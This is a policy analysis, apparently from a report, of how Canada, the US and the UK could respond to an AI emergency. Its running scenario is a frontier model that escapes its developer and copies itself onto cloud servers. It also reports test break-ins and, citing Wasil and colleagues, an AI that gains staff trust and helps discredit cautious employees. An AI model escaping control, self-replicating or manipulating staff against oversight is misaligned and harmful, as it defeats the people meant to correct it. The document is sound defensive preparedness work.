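Three such axes give eight combinations. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team preferred the more severe ones. The team's matrix has 28 scenarios, four fewer than four complete classes would contain.

The researchers assess 65 government capabilities against these scenarios. Each capability pairs a function with a target, such as containing a model's deployment. A rater first asks three yes-or-no questions, which the researchers call gates: whether the scenario creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time without specific preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater then scores from one to three how effective the capability would be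 and how much harm its use would cause others. Each scenario also has a severity level, from national to existential.

The researchers applied five decision rules to these ratings instead of combining the ratings into a single score. Each rule represents a strategy that a government might adopt.

| Decision rule | A capability counts in a scenario if it... |
|---|---|
| No-regret | meets a need and is at least partly effective, without severe side effects |
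| Decisive-only | changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | is at least partly effective and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | is at least partly effective and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | passes the load-bearing test in an existential scenario |

Under most of the rules, two forms of coordination ranked highest, mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries. Under the decisive-only rule, however, mobilizing institutions counted in only 4% of scenarios, or about one of the 28, while containing a model's deployment counted in 32%, or about nine. The raters thought coordination would help in almost every crisis but would rarely be decisive. In the case of the escaped model, a meeting of ministers and premiers would not itself suspend any accounts, but without some coordination the copies in Quebec might keep running after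 those in Ontario were shut down. The task force that AIGS wants would provide coordination, but Canada would still need people who could contain a model's deployment.

In some loss-of-control scenarios, as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities that the team rated were necessary. If that is right, a government that had built only 11 of those 12 might be little better off than one that had built none. But this result is partly due to the definition of "necessary". A capability counts as necessary if the response would fail without it or without other measures that depend on it, so early steps such as detection qualify almost automatically.

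Existing agencies seem better placed to handle biological attacks and cyberattacks than loss of control or concentration of power. The researchers estimated the gap between what the scenarios require and what a competent government could improvise at 62% for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. Health and cybersecurity agencies already do some of the work needed for the last two, but no agency has had to do such work for an escaped model.

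The pilot is very small. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. The raters were the researchers themselves rather than a panel of experienced officials, and their effectiveness ratings for measures no government has tried are informed guesses. The worst-case rule rests on just seven scenarios. One of the 52 unrated capabilities might have ranked first. Mengesha and colleagues make no strong claim for the ranking and present the pilot as a demonstration of the method.

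No government should set a budget by these numbers. But the researchers also recommend two steps that are inexpensive enough to justify on weak evidence: naming a lead institution for each type of crisis, and checking which working relationships the government already has with AI laboratories, suppliers and allied regulators. In several earlier crises in finance, cybersecurity and public health, governments built response networks only after the crisis had begun.

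### What the other plans would contribute

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) was an early source for most of the ideas in this field. It examines how the US government would handle three emergencies: a loss of control over an AI system, a foreign actor stealing a powerful model's weights, and someone using a released model to develop biological weapons. Its ten recommendations include hotlines with suitably trained staff, inspectors based inside AI companies, an emergency response unit, regular drills, and agreed triggers for putting a plan into action.

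Some of the developer's staff may not want to stop the model, although the hour-by-hour scenario above assumes that they do. In Wasil and colleagues' account of losing control, an AI system speeds up a company's research tenfold and wins the trust of many employees. It then helps its allies argue that the more cautious staff should not be trusted. Some employees are worried but don't know whom in government to contact. A hotline would help them, but only if they already knew about it.

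*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) deals mainly with how a government learns of a threat. Under the proposal, a company would have to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model, which is a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. One claim might be that the model cannot help someone without cybersecurity expertise to find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, even if nobody had been harmed, and the company would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could then coordinate containment, investigate the cause and require companies to improve their security. Ortega modelled these duties on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

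Ortega's definition of an incident is unusually practical because the company writes it down in advance, in terms its own engineers can check. But his proposal covers only publicly deployed models. The escaped model was unreleased, so it would have had no national security case and the 24-hour rule would not have applied. Ortega notes that companies could in principle write such cases for models they use internally. After the test incidents of 2026, that extension looks more important than it did when he wrote.

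The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, focuses on ministers' powers. Its September 2025 report says the UK government lacks those it would need to intervene in a crisis, according to Nathan Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary published by the law firm Burges Salmon. The centre proposes emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models. It also proposes requiring companies to report serious incidents. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that without new legislation officials might pull levers and find "that they're not really attached to anything". In his 34 proposals, he assumes that governments will not prevent companies from releasing dangerous models and must prepare for the consequences.

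In the escaped-model scenario, a power to restrict public access would achieve little, because the public never had access. A power to direct companies would be more useful, though perhaps more so against the cloud providers hosting the copies than against the American developer. Any country that copied the British proposal would have to define "AI company" broadly enough to include cloud providers.

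RAND has worked more directly on loss of control. In October 2025, Benjamin Boudreaux and three colleagues made the case for response planning and outlined how governments could begin. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. Participants played the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security, and had to recommend a response. An earlier RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found gaps in how governments would detect, escalate and contain such an incident, and no clear thresholds for starting an emergency response.

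Mengesha and colleagues criticize RAND's plan, the British report and the work of Wasil and colleagues for each covering one class of threat in depth and ignoring the others. The criticism is unfair to Wasil and colleagues, who covered three kinds of emergency. It describes RAND's loss-of-control plan reasonably well, but a government that feared an escaped model would want that depth.

Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) wrote *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper presents preparedness as a way to protect American leadership in AI, because a badly handled disaster could turn the public against the technology. It recommends that the government keep two kinds of playbook. A policy playbook would list the legal powers available for each type of risk and explain how to alert senior decision makers. An incident playbook would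 tell agencies how to contain the damage. Officials, companies and non-profits would rehearse their responses together, and a permanent review board with the power to demand evidence would investigate incidents afterwards. The paper also calls for American experts and officials to discuss incident response with China.

Crisis plans go out of date. The United States published its National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2016 and did not revise it substantially for eight years. AI changes much faster than that. In the 180 days the White House took to produce its AI Action Plan in 2025, the length of the software tasks that AI models could complete nearly tripled.

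The plans differ most over whether to compel AI companies to cooperate. CNAS would rely on voluntary cooperation for now and have a mandatory scheme ready in case that fails, while Ortega and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience want legal duties from the start. The case of the escaped model supports legal duties, at least for reporting, because a company that has just lost control of its best model has strong reasons to spend another day looking for it before reporting the loss.

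All of these plans were also written for the national government in Washington or London. They are of little use to Canada in a crisis where three provinces host the servers.

### Setting triggers in advance

Mengesha and colleagues admit that their method does not specify when a government should act. A government also needs triggers for that, which are agreed observations or events that move it from one level of response to the next.

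Gomez and colleagues offer the most detailed guide to deciding when an AI incident should go beyond national handling to international coordination. They took 27 candidate criteria from AI rules and from fields such as health, nuclear safety and finance, kept eight, and arranged them in a flowchart. An assessor first asks whether AI played a causal part, whether the event is in scope and whether it belongs on a short list that requires immediate escalation. If the event is not on the list, the assessor considers whether it is part of a pattern, how severe the harm is, whether the harm could cross borders, whether it could be irreversible and whether the event was a near miss. The result is escalation, an alert to other countries or no action.

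The team tried the flowchart on ten real cases. Five led to escalation, including a Chinese-linked espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code against several countries' critical infrastructure. Two led to alerts. The team discarded the other three, including an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Ten cases are too few to show that the criteria work in general, and other assessors might have judged some differently. The exercise was more useful for finding faults in existing rules, especially the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53.

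Waiting for confirmed harm is a common mistake. Containment has the best chance in the first hours, when the escaped model has hurt nobody, so a rule that required injuries or damage would take effect too late. Gomez and colleagues would escalate immediately if an AI system had evaded its developer's control, if someone had taken the weights of a model that could greatly help attackers, or if a model had given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction.

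Rules that apply to each event separately can also miss a pattern. The break-ins during security tests in 2026 look more serious together than individually, because similar incidents occurred at several companies. Gomez and colleagues recommend that assessors look for small incidents that share a cause and occur within a set period. This requires companies to share data, since no developer can see its rivals' incidents.

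The last fault is to borrow a legal threshold that nobody can measure quickly. One EU criterion, for example, is whether an incident infringes obligations that protect fundamental rights. A duty officer would have an hour to decide a question that could take a court a year. Governments can avoid this by agreeing on measurable substitutes beforehand and testing them in exercises.

Even well-written triggers can fail if the parties dispute where a threshold lies or whether someone has crossed it. Mengesha and colleagues warn that such disputes can block joint action, as they have in climate negotiations. When nobody knows where the danger begins, each party can hope it is still some way off and leave the costly measures to others. AI companies have published thresholds that differ substantially, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. In the escaped-model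 scenario, the developer might insist that it still had control, while a province hosting a large data centre might ask for more proof before anyone switched the centre off.

Mengesha and colleagues see a possible way around this. If the same capabilities rank highly under nearly every strategy, a government can start building them before it has settled the argument about risk. This works for coordination, which takes few resources and helps in most cases. It works less well for containment, which did not fit the pattern under the decisive-only rule. A mistaken containment order could also shut down a hospital's computers. Governments therefore need prior agreement most for the disruptive steps. They can make agreement easier to reach by choosing observable events as triggers, naming one official to rule on whether a trigger has been met, and keeping the early steps small and reversible.

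Several researchers have proposed severity scales. The Future Society, a non-profit, distinguishes between AI incidents, emergencies and crises, while Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use a scale that goes up to Level 5. A scale for Canada could have four levels.

| Level | Trigger | Who leads | First actions | Step down when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Watch | Tests show that a model can evade oversight or copy itself | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Obtain the test results; brief the lead department | The developer shows that its safeguards work |
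| 2. Alert | A model enters outside systems, but its developer can still stop it | Lead department | Warn provinces and allies; ask cloud companies to check for copies | The developer and an independent tester explain the cause |
| 3. Emergency | A model runs outside its developer's control, or someone steals the weights of a dangerous model | A minister named in advance | Suspend accounts simultaneously; open a joint operation with other countries; appoint one spokesperson | Searches find no active copy for 30 days |
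| 4. Crisis | Copies keep spreading after the first cut, or essential services fail in more than one province | Prime minister, with the premiers | Consider wider shutdowns and a legal declaration; keep essential services running | Services are back and the spread has stopped |

The escaped model would start at Level 3 of this ladder, so officials must be able to skip the lower levels. The 30-day limit is arbitrary, and experts might well choose a longer one for a model that could lie dormant. The limit is meant to give ministers a date on which they must either end the emergency or explain why it continues.

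Several of the break-ins during tests in 2026 would have reached Level 2, so a government with this ladder would have issued multiple alerts in a few months, none followed by an emergency. After enough of these, recipients might stop paying attention. Alerts should therefore require little of them, perhaps a phone call and a search of recent chip rentals, and officials should raise the threshold if the searches keep finding nothing.

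## Would existing emergency law allow it?

The task force that AIGS proposes would not need emergency powers. Governments need emergency law when they want to compel someone, for example to halt a training run, hand over logs or switch off servers that a customer has paid to use. Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom all have statutes that let the executive quickly issue some orders of this kind. Legislators wrote them for wars, strikes, natural disasters and hostile foreign powers, before frontier AI existed.

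### Canada's four kinds of emergency

The Government of Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) replaced the War Measures Act, under which a cabinet could proclaim that war or insurrection existed and the courts had to treat the proclamation as conclusive. Parliament wanted a narrower law. Section 3 defines a national emergency as an urgent, critical and temporary situation that does at least one of two things:

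- it seriously endangers the lives, health or safety of Canadians, on a scale or of a kind that a province lacks the capacity or authority to handle;
- it seriously threatens the federal government's ability to preserve Canada's sovereignty, security and territorial integrity.

Either way, the situation must also meet the last-resort test, which requires that it "cannot be effectively dealt with under any other law of Canada".

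Cabinet must then classify the emergency as one of four kinds, each with its own causes, powers and time limit. It can renew any of the four if it reasonably believes the emergency is continuing.

| Kind | Required cause | Expires after | Powers most relevant to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public welfare | Natural disaster, disease, accident or pollution | 90 days | Requisition property; direct people to provide essential services |
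| Public order | "Threats to the security of Canada" | 30 days | Restrict the use of specified property; take control of public utilities |
| International | Intimidation, coercion or serious force, involving Canada and another country | 60 days | Control a specified industry, including its equipment and facilities |
| War | Real or imminent armed conflict involving Canada or an ally | 120 days | Almost any order that cabinet reasonably believes necessary or advisable, but not conscription |

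Cabinet's emergency powers depend on what caused the emergency, which creates a problem for AI. Short of war, cabinet can take control of a whole industry only in an international emergency. If a private company lost control of its own model, cabinet would probably have only the narrower powers that apply to another kind of emergency.

For public order emergencies, Parliament took its definition of a security threat from Canada's *Canadian Security Intelligence Service Act* (1985). A minister's summary of the definition in the House of Commons, recorded on openparliament.ca, lists espionage, sabotage, foreign-influenced activities, terrorism and subversion, and excludes lawful protest. A foreign state that stole a model's weights would probably be committing espionage, but a model that copied itself because of a testing mistake does not obviously fit any of these categories. Ministers would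 therefore have to know the cause of an escape before they knew which powers they had, and the cause is often still unclear on the first day.

A declaration takes effect on the day cabinet issues it, but within seven sitting days ministers must put a motion to confirm it before both houses of Parliament, with their reasons and a report on their consultations with the provinces. If either house rejects the motion, the emergency ends that day. Ten senators or twenty members of the House of Commons can also force a later vote on ending it. A joint committee reviews how the government uses its powers. The government must hold an inquiry afterwards and give Parliament the report within 360 days of the emergency's end.

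Cabinet must also show most of its orders to both houses within two sitting days. In some cases it can keep an order unpublished and send it to the committee, whose members swear an oath of secrecy and can revoke or amend the order. This could matter in an AI emergency, because publishing a list of servers that officials planned to search might warn the people or AI systems using them.

### The convoy case

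Cabinet has used the act once. In late January 2022, protesters against COVID-19 rules drove hundreds of trucks and other vehicles to Ottawa, and protesters elsewhere blocked border crossings. On 14 February, Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency. Among other measures, it banned some public assemblies and directed banks to freeze assets (Bronskill, 2026, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal over use of Emergencies*). The government revoked the declaration nine days later.

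The inquiry commission and the courts disagreed about whether the declaration was lawful. The commission, which held the mandatory inquiry, concluded in early 2023 that the government had met the legal standard. Federal Court judge Richard Mosley ruled in January 2024 that it had not, although he admitted that he had first leaned the other way and might have agreed with ministers if he had been part of their discussions. Three appeal judges unanimously upheld his ruling in January 2026.

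*Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) matters for AI because the Federal Court of Appeal judges explained what a cabinet has to prove. The government had relied on the part of the CSIS definition that covers "serious violence" for a political or ideological purpose. The judges held that violence against people must involve at least bodily harm. They found one clear threat of such harm, at the Coutts, Alberta border crossing, where police seized 14 firearms and charged four people with conspiracy to commit murder. Police had largely dealt with that threat before cabinet acted.

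The judges also accepted that serious violence against property could include destroying infrastructure that supplies energy to homes and industry, but not the purely economic losses from a blocked bridge. On that reading, an AI-assisted attack that wrecked a power grid for political ends could qualify, but mass unemployment caused by AI could not.

The government's own records weakened its case. CSIS had found no threat to the security of Canada, as its statute defines the term. The country's top civil servant requested a second assessment, but cabinet went ahead before it was complete. Officials advised the prime minister that the situation met the definition, but that this conclusion "may be vulnerable to challenge".

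The government also failed the last-resort test. On the day of the declaration, the head of the federal police wrote that officers had not yet exhausted their existing tools. Ottawa needed more police officers, and creating new offences did not provide them. The judges did not expect a cabinet to check every statute during a crisis, and they agreed that existing law has to work in practice. But ministers had left almost no record of why it would not work, and the judges rejected reasons that government lawyers supplied afterwards.

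Some of the emergency measures also violated the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. According to the Federal Court of Appeal's own summary, *2026 FCA 6* (2026), the government had criminalized protest even by people who were not breaching the peace, and had required banks to disclose customers' property without a warrant or specific procedures.

On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal, along with cross-appeals by two civil liberties groups. The court's docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) lists written arguments as due between February and May 2027 but gives no hearing date. The appeal court's interpretation will therefore guide any Canadian government that considers declaring an AI emergency in the coming months.

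The government argues that the lower courts' reasoning "neuters" the act and that the judges relied on hindsight, according to The Canadian Press' *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). The Supreme Court might be sympathetic, because common law courts usually defer reflexively to the executive when they review declarations of emergency, according to *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), a post on the legal blog Administrative Law Matters. But the appeal judges based most of their criticism on documents that ministers already had when they acted, or could have waited for.

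### Could Canada use the act against an escaped model?

The escaped-model scenario fits best as a public welfare emergency caused by an "accident". The act does not define that word, and a court might read it narrowly because it appears beside pollution, disease and natural disasters, but a model's escape through its developer's mistake is an accident in the ordinary sense. The emergency need only be one that "may result" in danger to life or property, so cabinet could act before any harm occurred. It could then requisition servers and order cloud companies' engineers to help find the copies. The government would owe reasonable compensation to people who suffered losses as a result, perhaps including customers whose systems went offline.

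Cabinet would still have to show that the escape seriously endangered Canadians. Since nobody has been hurt at the start of the scenario, the argument would depend on the model's capabilities. In the convoy case, the judges gave little weight to statements about what the protests "could" lead to. A test report showing that the model had taken over hardened networks would be much better evidence than a minister's general fear of AI. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's access to test results therefore matters legally as well as technically.

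The last-resort test could be the harder one to pass. Cabinet does not need the act if cloud companies suspend the accounts when officials ask, and police can seek ordinary warrants to search and seize computers. If the government lacks people who can trace the copies, the act will help only so far as cabinet can direct private engineers to do it. Cabinet would have its strongest case if a provider refused to cooperate, or if warrants could not reach hundreds of servers in three provinces before the model moved again. It should record this reasoning at the time. An order to search customers' data would also need clear limits and procedures, or the government might repeat the mistake it made with the banks.

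AI development in general is a poor fit for the act. It is not temporary, and it is not an accident, an armed conflict or an act of coercion by another country. The last-resort test might be easier to pass. The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died in Parliament in January 2025, so a government could argue that little existing Canadian law addresses the danger. But a gap in the law would not make a long-term industry an urgent and temporary situation.

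### American emergency powers

An American president can declare an emergency much more easily. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 does not define "emergency", so the president decides what counts. The declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, as presidents have done with some emergencies for decades. Congress can end one sooner by joint resolution, but the president can veto it, so opponents usually need two-thirds of both chambers.

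The main limits are in the separate statutes that a president must name when declaring the emergency. The most important for AI is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. It applies to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad and endangers the country's security, foreign policy or economy. The president may then investigate, block, regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

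In Executive Order 14105, issued on 9 August 2023, President Joe Biden used IEEPA to declare an emergency over the progress of "countries of concern" in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI with military or intelligence uses. China, including Hong Kong and Macau, is the only such country the order names. Treasury rules in force since January 2025 require Americans to report some investments in Chinese AI companies and ban others, including investments in companies developing models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

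The emergency behind Order 14105 ends unless the president renews it each August, as Biden did in 2024. The investment controls now have a second legal basis, because Congress wrote a similar programme into the annual defence act of December 2025. They would therefore not necessarily end if a president let the emergency lapse.

Biden's declaration shows that AI can be the subject of a legal emergency, but it offers little help to Bernie Sanders. Biden identified a rival's progress as the threat, and his remedy was to keep American money and expertise away from that rival while letting American laboratories carry on as before.

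The Supreme Court has since narrowed what presidents can do with IEEPA. Donald Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the act to impose tariffs, which at one point brought the total rate on most Chinese goods to 145%. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, six of the nine justices ruled that the act does not authorize tariffs. The Court considered whether the power to "regulate" imports includes a power to tax them, not whether drugs and trade deficits were real emergencies. Even if a court accepts that an emergency exists, it may still find that the act does not grant the power a president claims.

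Three of the six justices in the majority went further and relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress when the executive claims a power of great economic or political significance. They saw no exception for emergency statutes. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough, so the view about emergencies is not a holding of the Court. A president who wanted to control the AI industry under a vague phrase in a 1970s statute would still have to take it seriously.

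A ban on foreign access to American models is easier to defend under IEEPA than a tariff, because the act expressly lets a president "prohibit" exports. But the act exempts information and informational materials, and federal judges cited that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok. A company could argue that the exemption also covers model weights.

A pause on training inside the United States would be much harder to defend, because the danger that Sanders describes comes mainly from American companies in American data centres. Government lawyers could cite a laboratory's foreign investors as the foreign interest that IEEPA requires. But they would still have to show that the threat came mainly from abroad, and they would be using a law about foreign threats to take general control of a domestic industry.

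In the escaped-model scenario, IEEPA might let the president freeze foreign-owned accounts that hosted copies of the model or paid for them. But the threat began in an American laboratory, so a judge might doubt that the act applied. The government has better tools in ordinary law. In 2021, for example, the FBI obtained court approval to delete malicious code from hundreds of privately owned American computers without asking the owners beforehand. It might seek similar approval to remove copies of the model, although that could be technically harder.

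### The Defense Production Act and vetting before release

The Defense Production Act of 1950 works differently, because a president can use its main powers without declaring an emergency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work, and Title III provides financial incentives to expand production. The original act also let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The remaining powers are better suited to speeding AI up than to slowing it down. A president could require chipmakers to fill a military order first, but would struggle to find a power to stop a training run.

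Congress has let the Defense Production Act's main powers lapse before, including in October 2025. A law passed that November revived them until 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025), and the December defence act extended them to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). That date has passed, so the powers are in force now only if Congress has extended them again.

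A few provisions never expire, including one that lets competing companies make voluntary agreements for national defence, with government approval and some protection from antitrust law. It could be useful in an AI emergency, because rival laboratories and cloud companies would need to quickly share information about an escaped model.

The main dispute over the Defense Production Act concerns vetting, which would require a company to get the government's approval before releasing a model. Biden took a partial step towards this in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which cited the act to require companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to submit reports that included safety test results. Critics called this a misuse of a law about industrial supply, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

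The question came up again in May 2026, when news reports described a White House plan to review models before deployment. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a process like drug approval. Frazier (2026), in *The End of the AI Binary*, accepted that some vetting was needed but argued that the president had no legal basis to impose it. He reasoned that Congress did not write the Defense Production Act or related emergency provisions for that purpose, and that after dozens of hearings on AI it had chosen not to create a vetting system. He compared the situation to 1952, when the Supreme Court blocked President Harry Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War.

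Frazier overstates part of the constitutional argument. He quotes Justice Robert Jackson's view in the steel case that a president's power is "at its lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize industrial plants a few years before Truman seized the steel mills. But Jackson put cases where Congress has stayed silent in a middle category, where the answer is less certain, and AI fits that category better because Congress has mostly failed to decide what to do about it.

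But Frazier is probably right about vetting. The Defense Production Act already allows surveys of industry, and a legal duty to report test results resembles those. Requiring companies to wait for permission is a licensing system, however, and nothing in Title I or Title III clearly creates one. The government might require a company to accept a contract to have its model tested, but the company could still release the model the next day. Several leading laboratories have voluntarily agreed to federal testing, which gives officials information but no power to block a release.

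### The United Kingdom's broader test

British ministers can make emergency regulations under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the UK's security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption to communications, health services, or supplies of money, food, water or energy. The cause matters only in the part of the definition on war and terrorism. Ministers could therefore respond to an escaped model before they knew whether theft, an engineer's carelessness or the model's own actions had caused the escape.

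The emergency must also have happened, be happening or be about to happen, and the regulations must be necessary and urgently needed to prevent, control or mitigate it. Ministers must believe that relying on existing legislation would risk serious delay, or that the legislation might not be effective enough. This is easier to satisfy than Canada's last-resort test, because ministers don't have to be certain that existing legislation would be inadequate.

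If these conditions are met, the regulations can do almost anything an act of Parliament could do, such as requisition property without compensation, as long as they are proportionate. But ministers cannot use them to ban strikes or amend the Human Rights Act, and offences under them carry at most three months in prison. The regulations lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. They lapse sooner unless both houses of Parliament approve them within seven days of receiving them.

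British governments declared emergencies 12 times between 1920 and 1974 under an earlier law, mostly because of strikes. No government used Part 2 in its first two decades, even during COVID-19. Ministers relied on public health law instead, and Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 within a week of its introduction. The pandemic suggests that ministers might also use other laws to deal with AI development in general. If they have time to ask Parliament for a new law, they will find it hard to claim that they urgently need emergency regulations instead.

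The Centre for Long-Term Resilience wants separate AI emergency powers for British ministers. In a severe enough crisis, ministers could probably write much of what it proposes into regulations under Part 2. But they would be drafting technical orders within hours for companies they might know little about, and the threat of three months in prison may not deter an executive in California. More importantly, they cannot use Part 2 until an emergency exists or is about to happen. The centre's proposed duty to report serious incidents would apply before that, and without early reports ministers may not learn of an emergency in time.

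### How each law handles the two cases

| Law | AI development in general | Escaped-model scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Canada: Emergencies Act | Fails: not temporary, and none of the required causes fits | Possible as an "accident", with evidence of serious danger and proof that other laws would not work |
| US: National Emergencies Act | Passes: the president decides what counts as an emergency | Passes, but gives no powers by itself |
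| US: IEEPA | Mostly fails: the main danger is domestic; controls on foreign access are possible | Doubtful: the threat began in an American laboratory |
| US: Defense Production Act | No clear power to halt training or license releases | Could put urgent federal contracts first, if its main powers are in force |
| UK: Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 | Probably fails: Parliament has time to legislate | Passes if the copies threaten serious damage in the UK |

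In the scenario, no copy is in Britain. British ministers could still make regulations, because the law covers emergencies abroad, but they would have to show that this one threatened serious damage at home. They might order British power companies to disconnect vulnerable systems, but they could not switch off a server in Dublin. Canada would have a similar problem with the developer, whose staff and logs are mostly in the United States.

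### Ordinary regulation or a new emergency statute

Ordinary regulation suits AI development better than any of these emergency laws. It can require companies to test models, report incidents and keep logs for as long as the industry exists, and companies can challenge the rules in court. The Coronavirus Act shows that Parliament can legislate quickly when it is frightened, despite the usual objection that legislatures are slow. But members had only days to examine that long and complicated law, which is a reason to legislate before an emergency.

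Ordinary laws can also let ministers act quickly. In March 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Canada's transport minister barred the aircraft from Canadian airspace without declaring a national emergency. He could act within hours because aviation law already gave him the authority and his department understood aircraft. A comparable law for AI might let a minister order a cloud company to isolate particular servers.

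Governments have begun to draft laws that would let them direct companies on cybersecurity, but these do not clearly cover the escaped-model scenario. In Canada, Bill C-8, introduced in June 2025, would let cabinet direct operators in sectors such as banking, energy and telecommunications to protect critical systems. As introduced, it did not list cloud computing among the vital services it covered. A British bill introduced in November 2025 is closer to what the scenario requires. It would regulate large data centres and let ministers direct regulated companies when national security is at risk.

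A purpose-built AI emergency statute would go further, with stronger powers and a separate trigger. For Canada, the most useful change would be to let the government act if a dangerous model was running outside its developer's control or if someone had taken its weights, even if officials couldn't explain how it happened. Parliament could then limit the powers to those needed for containment, such as orders to preserve evidence, disclose which customers had rented suspicious amounts of computing power, and isolate named servers. A judge might review each order within 72 hours, and each might expire after 14 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. These periods are illustrative, but even short ones would give officials more time than they have on the first day of the scenario.

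Such a statute has drawbacks. Legislators would have to define a dangerous model, and a definition based on training compute could be out of date within a year or two. For this reason, Frazier recommends sunset clauses, fixed reviews and ways to withdraw rules, although he is discussing vetting, not emergency powers. Ministers might also use the power because it is convenient, when a phone call to the cloud company would be enough.

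The new statute would also make it harder to justify declaring a national emergency over AI under the Emergencies Act, because cabinet must first find the "other laws of Canada" inadequate, and the statute would be one of those laws. This is mostly an advantage, since officials could use the narrow statute to contain a single escaped model, while cabinet kept the Emergencies Act for a crisis in which copies of the model kept spreading or hospitals and power grids began to fail.

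## How could ministries be made to act together?

Even a well-drafted emergency statute leaves open which minister gives the order, who briefs that minister and what happens if a colleague objects. In the escaped-model scenario, at least six members of the Canadian cabinet would have reason to get involved. The AI minister knows the developers, the defence minister oversees the agency that traces intrusions, and the public safety minister is responsible for the federal police. The industry minister's department houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the foreign minister would have to call Dublin and Singapore, and the finance minister would have to find money. Each could take a sensible step that undermined a colleague's work. For example, if the police seized a server, technicians following the model's traffic might lose the trail to the next copy.

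### Four designs

Governments can organize a response across ministries in four basic ways. They can make one ministry responsible in advance for a particular kind of emergency (a "lead department"), form a committee under the head of government, appoint a single coordinator with authority across departments, or create a new ministry.

| Design | How information rises | Who settles disputes | Who controls money | Who staffs it |
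|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead department | Through its own officials to its minister | The lead minister by persuasion, then cabinet | Each department, from its own budget | Its own civil servants, with liaison officers from elsewhere |
| Committee under the head of government | Departments brief a central secretariat, which writes one paper for the meeting | The chair | Departments, with the finance minister at the table | Central officials, some on loan |
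| Single coordinator | Departments report to the coordinator, who briefs the head of government | The coordinator, while the head of government backs the decision | Usually departments, sometimes a dedicated fund | A small team, mostly on loan |
| New ministry | Up one hierarchy to one minister | That minister, or cabinet if other ministries object | The new ministry, from funds the legislature votes | Permanent staff, many of them transferred |

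Putting one department in the lead works best when the emergency clearly falls within its remit. Canada grounded the Boeing 737 MAX quickly because one minister had both the legal power and the experts. No department is so clearly responsible for AI. The officials who understand AI models mostly work in economic ministries, which have little experience of crises, and security agencies, which have that experience, might need help with the models. A lead minister also cannot give orders to a colleague of equal rank.

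A prime minister who chairs a committee can settle disputes during its meetings, because ministers owe their jobs to the prime minister. Between meetings, the committee depends on its secretariat to follow up with departments and notice when one has not done what it promised. If the secretariat is weak, the meetings become a series of departmental reports.

A government can appoint a coordinator in a day. In February 2025, Canada made Kevin Brosseau its "fentanyl czar", and the Privy Council Office placed him under the prime minister's national security adviser. But a coordinator's authority depends on the head of government's support, and departments soon notice if that support fades. It helps if the coordinator also has control of money. Kate Bingham, who chaired Britain's Vaccine Taskforce in 2020, reported directly to the prime minister, and a small panel of ministers could approve her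 purchases quickly. She would have achieved much less under the normal approval process.

A new ministry takes far longer to set up. The US Department of Homeland Security opened in 2003 with staff from 22 agencies. Its response to Hurricane Katrina two years later drew severe criticism, and Congress then rewrote the duties of the department's emergency management agency. A government that started building a ministry after a model escaped would not have it ready before the crisis ended. The AI department that Bernie Sanders proposes would write and enforce permanent rules, which suits a ministry better than crisis response does.

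These designs can also be combined. Most governments leave smaller emergencies to a lead department and bring in the centre when an emergency grows, so the response depends heavily on how quickly somebody decides that it has grown.

### Canada's present machinery

Canada has most of the agencies it would need, but they answer to different ministers.

| Body | Answers to | Likely job if a model escaped |
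|---|---|---|
| AI minister | Prime minister | Contact the developer and foreign counterparts |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Industry department | Judge what the model could do next |
| Public Safety Canada | Public safety and emergency management ministers | Coordinate federal departments |
| Communications Security Establishment, which includes the Cyber Centre | Defence minister | Trace copies and advise cloud companies |
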